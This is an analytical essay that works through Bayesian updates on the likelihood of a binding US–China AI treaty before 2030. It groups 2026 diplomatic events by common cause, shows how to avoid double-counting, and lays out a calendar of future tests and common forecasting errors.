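Adoption of a shared standard is one of the more likely of these signs but the easiest to miss, because it would probably appear in an annex that few reporters read. If officials running the incident channel used the OECD's taxonomy, or a test method from an international standards body, that would support the stepping-stone view, and neither government would have to admit that it had joined anything. Separate American and Chinese standards for AI agents, which experts at the July forum thought possible, would be evidence against that view.

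Membership lists are a slower indicator. If many countries belong to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, the two projects are not yet blocs, and their shared members may press for rules that work in both. If the overlap shrinks from year to year, a later treaty would have to reconcile two sets of institutions as well as two governments. A request by Washington or Beijing to join the other's project would be a much clearer sign, but forecasters should check the terms, because a government that joins as an observer, or with an exemption for its own laboratories, has accepted very little.

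## Combining the signs into one forecast

Between May and November 2026, the US and China held three summits, the heads of several American AI companies asked for slower AI development, and Trump refused to limit development. To combine these events into one probability, a forecaster has to decide which ones add new evidence and which repeat evidence already counted.

The update below is illustrative. Most of its ratios are guesses, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones. The update starts from 12%, the time-adjusted chance that a treaty binds both countries before 1 January 2030.

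### Eight events

Each ratio in the table is what the event would justify if it were the only news of the year.

| Group | Event in 2026 | Low | Central | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral relations | Beijing: agreement to hold AI talks, May | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Ended a two-year gap in official talks |
| Bilateral relations | Washington: dialogue and incident channel, September | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | Both governments published nearly the same text |
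| Bilateral relations | New US chip rule, 16 November | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Washington tightens controls every year, and China kept talking |
| Bilateral relations | Shenzhen: talk of guardrails, November | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Friendly, but no joint text on AI |
| Domestic politics | Company heads call for pacing, September | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Industry support helped earlier treaties, but few named a rule |
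| Domestic politics | Trump opposes anything that would control AI, November | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | He would have to sign, but he contradicts himself |
| Technical means | Nvidia requires tracking software abroad, 30 November | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Shows where chips are, not what they do |
| Multilateral activity | Weapons talks in Geneva avoid the word "negotiate", 21 November | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 | A few reluctant countries can block consensus |

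The range for Trump's speech is wide because he said something quite different the same week. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump and Xi both want regulations. The low ratio applies if the speech is settled policy, and the high ratio applies if it is one remark among many.

### Three summits, one thaw

The three summits probably all came from one improvement in relations. A newspaper reader who gave each summit a ratio of 1.3 would be right to multiply the ratios only if each summit had its own cause.

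Suppose the chance of a thaw in 2026 was 80% if a treaty is coming and 60% if not. Each summit has a 90% chance of producing friendly words about AI during a thaw and a 10% chance otherwise.

| Friendly words at | If a treaty is coming | If not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summit | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% | 1.28 |
| All three summits | 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 58.3% | 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ = 43.8% | 1.33 |

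Friendly summits can only show that there is a thaw, so three are hardly better evidence than one. Even a hundred couldn't raise the likelihood ratio above 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, which moves a 12% forecast to 15%. Multiplying together three ratios of 1.28, one for each summit, would give about 2.1 and wrongly move the forecast to 22%.

Events in 2026 fit this model fairly well. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the results of the first two summits: trade and investment bodies, a framework for tariff cuts, a longer truce and better communication on AI risks. The planned military memorandum on crisis communication also came out of the September summit. A new view of AI is unlikely to be the cause, since so many subjects improved together.

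A shared cause can also disappear all at once. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and his term ends in January 2029. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see nearer threats in the chip rule, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. But Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

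Bad news can have a shared cause too. Before the September summit, Trump wrote in a post that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he was rejecting guardrails in public while officials discussed them with China. He had also told the UN that the US would not rein AI in. A forecaster who applied a factor of 0.9 three times, for the post, the UN speech and the November speech, would cut a 15% forecast to 11%. Treating all three as one man's opinion and applying the factor once would cut it to 14%.

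### One update per group

The simplest remedy is to sort the events by cause and update once for each group.

In the bilateral group, the summits count only once, at the highest of their three ratios. That ratio is then multiplied by the ratio for the chip rule. In the low case, the chip rule almost exactly cancels the effect of the summits.

The domestic group needs a correction because its evidence overlaps with the bilateral group's, since the same fear of powerful models drove both. In July Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said a treaty with China might have to be "on the table", as NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports. His support is weaker evidence than a hawk's support would usually be, because he was mainly worried that China would get around the safeguards on models like Anthropic's Mythos, and alarm about Mythos had already helped to start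 the talks in Beijing. The company heads were reacting to similar dangers. In the central case their ratio therefore falls from 1.1 to 1.05, and multiplying by 0.9 for Trump's opposition gives 0.95.

| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral relations | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Domestic politics | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Technical means | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Multilateral activity | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
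| Product of the four | 0.63 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| **A forecast of 12% becomes** | **8%** | **14%** | **24%** |
| If all eight events are multiplied instead | 9% | 18% | 39% |

In the central case, the odds become 0.136 × 1.17 = 0.160, which is a probability of 14%. Seven months of unusually busy diplomacy have therefore raised the forecast by about two percentage points.

Naively multiplying the likelihood ratios adds four percentage points to the forecast in the central case and 15 in the high case. The error is largest for people who are already optimistic, because they assign every summit a high likelihood ratio and then count it in full.

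How to group the events is also a judgement. A forecaster could argue that the chip rule belongs with domestic politics, since a scandal over smuggled chips apparently hastened it. Moving it would not change the forecast in the central case, because its ratio there is 1. The choice matters more for events with large ratios, and a forecaster who is unsure where to put one can try it in both groups and see whether the forecast changes.

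### The judgement that matters most

The range runs from 8%, if every group is at its low value, to 24%, if every group is at its high value, and both cases are unlikely. But the range also holds the 12% fixed, and that is the least well supported number in the calculation.

Changing one judgement at a time, with the others at their central values, shows which ones matter:

| Judgement | Values tried | Resulting forecast |
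|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% to 17% | 6% to 19% |
| Bilateral relations | 1.0 to 1.8 | 11% to 18% |
| Domestic politics | 0.7 to 1.2 | 11% to 17% |
| Technical means | 1.0 to 1.1 | 14% to 15% |
| Multilateral activity | 0.9 to 1.0 | 13% to 14% |

The final forecast depends heavily on the starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 5%, based on the autonomous weapons ban, ends at 6%, and one who starts at the undiscounted 17% ends at 19%. Varying the starting probability along with everything else widens the range to 3–33%.

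The most important event is the thaw between Trump and Xi, which could make limits on AI more likely or only make trade deals more likely. A ratio of 1.0 means the thaw affects only trade issues such as soybeans and tariffs, while 1.8 means the leaders are building a relationship they will later use for AI. The evidence so far fits the first reading better, but the September texts are too specific to dismiss.

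### The same events and an easier target

The forecast could instead be about a written political commitment: a text that both governments publish by the end of 2027, in which the two leaders promise to do, or not to do, something with AI beyond talking to each other. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons would have qualified. The September texts don't qualify, because in them the leaders promise only a dialogue and a channel.

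The Lima text was the only one of its kind in the two and a half years between Woodside and the Beijing summit, a rate of 0.4 a year. At that rate, the chance of another in the 13 months to the end of 2027 is about 35%. One case is a very thin basis for a rate, but it is enough for a comparison.

| Evidence | Treaty before 2030 | Written commitment by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 12% | 35% |
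| US–China thaw | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Bessent's account of the military understanding | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Forecast** | **14%** | **59%** |

The thaw in relations matters more here because two leaders on good terms can agree on a one-sentence statement in a week, without legislators to approve it or inspectors to verify it. Trump's dislike of regulation hardly matters, since a promise about what armies do costs American companies little.

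Bessent's account of the understanding on military AI is the clearest case of one event affecting two forecasts differently. It doesn't change the forecast for the treaty, which has to cover development. But it raises the chance of a written commitment from 49% to 59%, because the leaders apparently already agree on what it would say. The increase isn't larger because they didn't write it down when they had a good chance to, on the same day that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration promising to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026)).

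If both readouts from Miami include the understanding, the easier forecast goes straight to 100%. The treaty forecast stays at 14%.

### A calendar of tests, 2026–2028

Writing down an update before the event makes it much harder to explain away the result. Each row below starts from 14% and assumes nothing else has changed.

| Date | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi both promise in Miami to make developers report serious incidents, including in testing, from a fixed date | 22% | 14% |
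| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce continues | 15% | 8% |
| 31 January 2027 | White House Accord companies announce minimum internal controls | 14% | 14% |
| 31 March 2027 | The incident channel is open, or the SI Dialogue has met again or set a date | 15% | 8% |
| 2027, in Geneva | Both powers sign the AI summit's declaration | 15% | 12% |
| 23 November 2027 | Both powers have accepted a UN framework on AI risk | 39% | 14% |
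| 31 December 2027 | A federal duty to report AI incidents is law | 20% | 12% |
| 31 December 2027 | Both governments have endorsed one test method | 20% | 13% |
| 31 December 2027 | Formal treaty negotiations have opened | 62% | 8% |
| 1 July 2028 | Formal treaty negotiations have opened | 61% | 1% |
| End of 2028 | Both powers have accepted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons | 33% | 14% |

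Four of these rows need new estimates. The chance of passing the March test is 90% if a treaty is coming and 80% if not. The corresponding figures are 4% and 1% for the UN framework, 95% and 10% for negotiations by July 2028, and 6% and 2% for the weapons instrument.

The table includes the Accord as an example of a test that shouldn't move the forecast. In addition to the auditors and internal controls, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would probably complete these modest tasks with or without a treaty. A missed deadline would be considerable evidence about voluntary rules in America but very little evidence about the Chinese government.

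The March test is more useful because it checks whether officials are doing what their leaders promised. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November neither side had said publicly what would happen after an alert. A channel that opens without an answer to that question would barely pass the test.

The November 2027 date comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted comparable assessments and common terms, but not a single model for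 every country. The framework might well appear on time without the United States, so the row requires both powers to accept it. If the framework contained no legal duties, a ratio of 4 would be far too high.

Some rows overlap. If the truce lapsed in January and the dialogue had stalled by March, both would probably have the same cause, so the forecast should fall to about 8%, not to the 4% that multiplying would give. The two rows on negotiations apply in sequence. If there are no talks by the end of 2027, the forecast falls to 8%, and after another six months without them it falls to 1%.

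The US presidential election in November 2028 comes too late to matter much for a treaty before 2030, unless negotiations are already under way and the winner has promised to stop them.

Only one column of each row will ever apply, so nobody will learn whether the other was right. Metaculus had this problem with its paired forecasts on TikTok and an AI treaty. The US did act against TikTok, so Metaculus annulled the 5% that forecasters had given in *US-China AI Treaty?* for the case where it didn't. A forecaster can still score the overall chance of each row's event. The March row implies an 81% chance (0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.8) that the test will be passed, which anyone can check against the result by April.

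### Common errors and how to spot them

**Forecasters can count the same news more than once.** Bessent described the military understanding on television on 20 November. Reuters and Bloomberg reported it that day, and VOA published its translated article with experts' comments the following week. A reader who raised the forecast after each article would have updated three times on one interview. A forecast that climbs in small steps after a single event is a sign of this mistake. Keeping a log with one line per event, rather than one per article, usually fixes it.

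If there is no news and the yearly chance stays constant, a forecast of 14% in December 2026 should fall to 9% by January 2028 and 5% by January 2029, because less time remains. Leaving it at 14% after a quiet year therefore implies a higher yearly chance, even if nobody meant to raise it. The opposite mistake is to count the lost time twice. Someone who lowers the forecast because no negotiations opened in 2027 has already allowed for most of the lost time, and shouldn't also subtract the full amount for the passing year.

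Forecasters can mistake a change in the question for a change in the odds. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a 35% chance that the US and China would sign an AI treaty before 2030. Three months earlier, its question on whether they would be party to one had shown 20%. A forecaster who switched from one question to the other would have reported a 15-point rise that no event had caused. In diplomacy, the question usually changes through a loose word such as "deal" or "guardrails". If a forecast jumps on a day when nothing happened, the definition has probably changed.

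**Treating scheduled meetings as news.** Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported on 1 July that the US was planning the G20 around a meeting with Xi. Five months later, Trump announced that Xi would attend (Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). Suppose the meeting already had a 90% chance of happening, and that cancelling it would cut the forecast from 14% to 10%. Confirmation would then raise the forecast by less than half a percentage point, so only a cancellation should change it much.

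Votes can be just as predictable. In November a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full General Assembly will consider it in December (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). Mostly the same governments will vote in mostly the same way, so the second result should not change the forecast. The resolution also excludes military uses and is mostly about access to AI, which has little to do with limits on frontier models.

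**Counting only the signs that appear makes the forecast too high.** Suppose a forecaster lists six independent signs to watch for in 2027, each with a 60% chance of appearing if a treaty is coming and a 45% chance if not. If three appear, counting only those raises the forecast from 14% to 28%. Also counting the three that didn't appear brings it back down to 13%. A forecaster making this mistake will have a log with no entries for signs that didn't appear.

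The eight events in the worked update have this weakness, since all of them happened. The most important possible omission is the separate round of the SI Dialogue due in November. If officials confirm that it never took place, the forecast should fall from 14% to about 9%, a bigger change than the eight events produced together.
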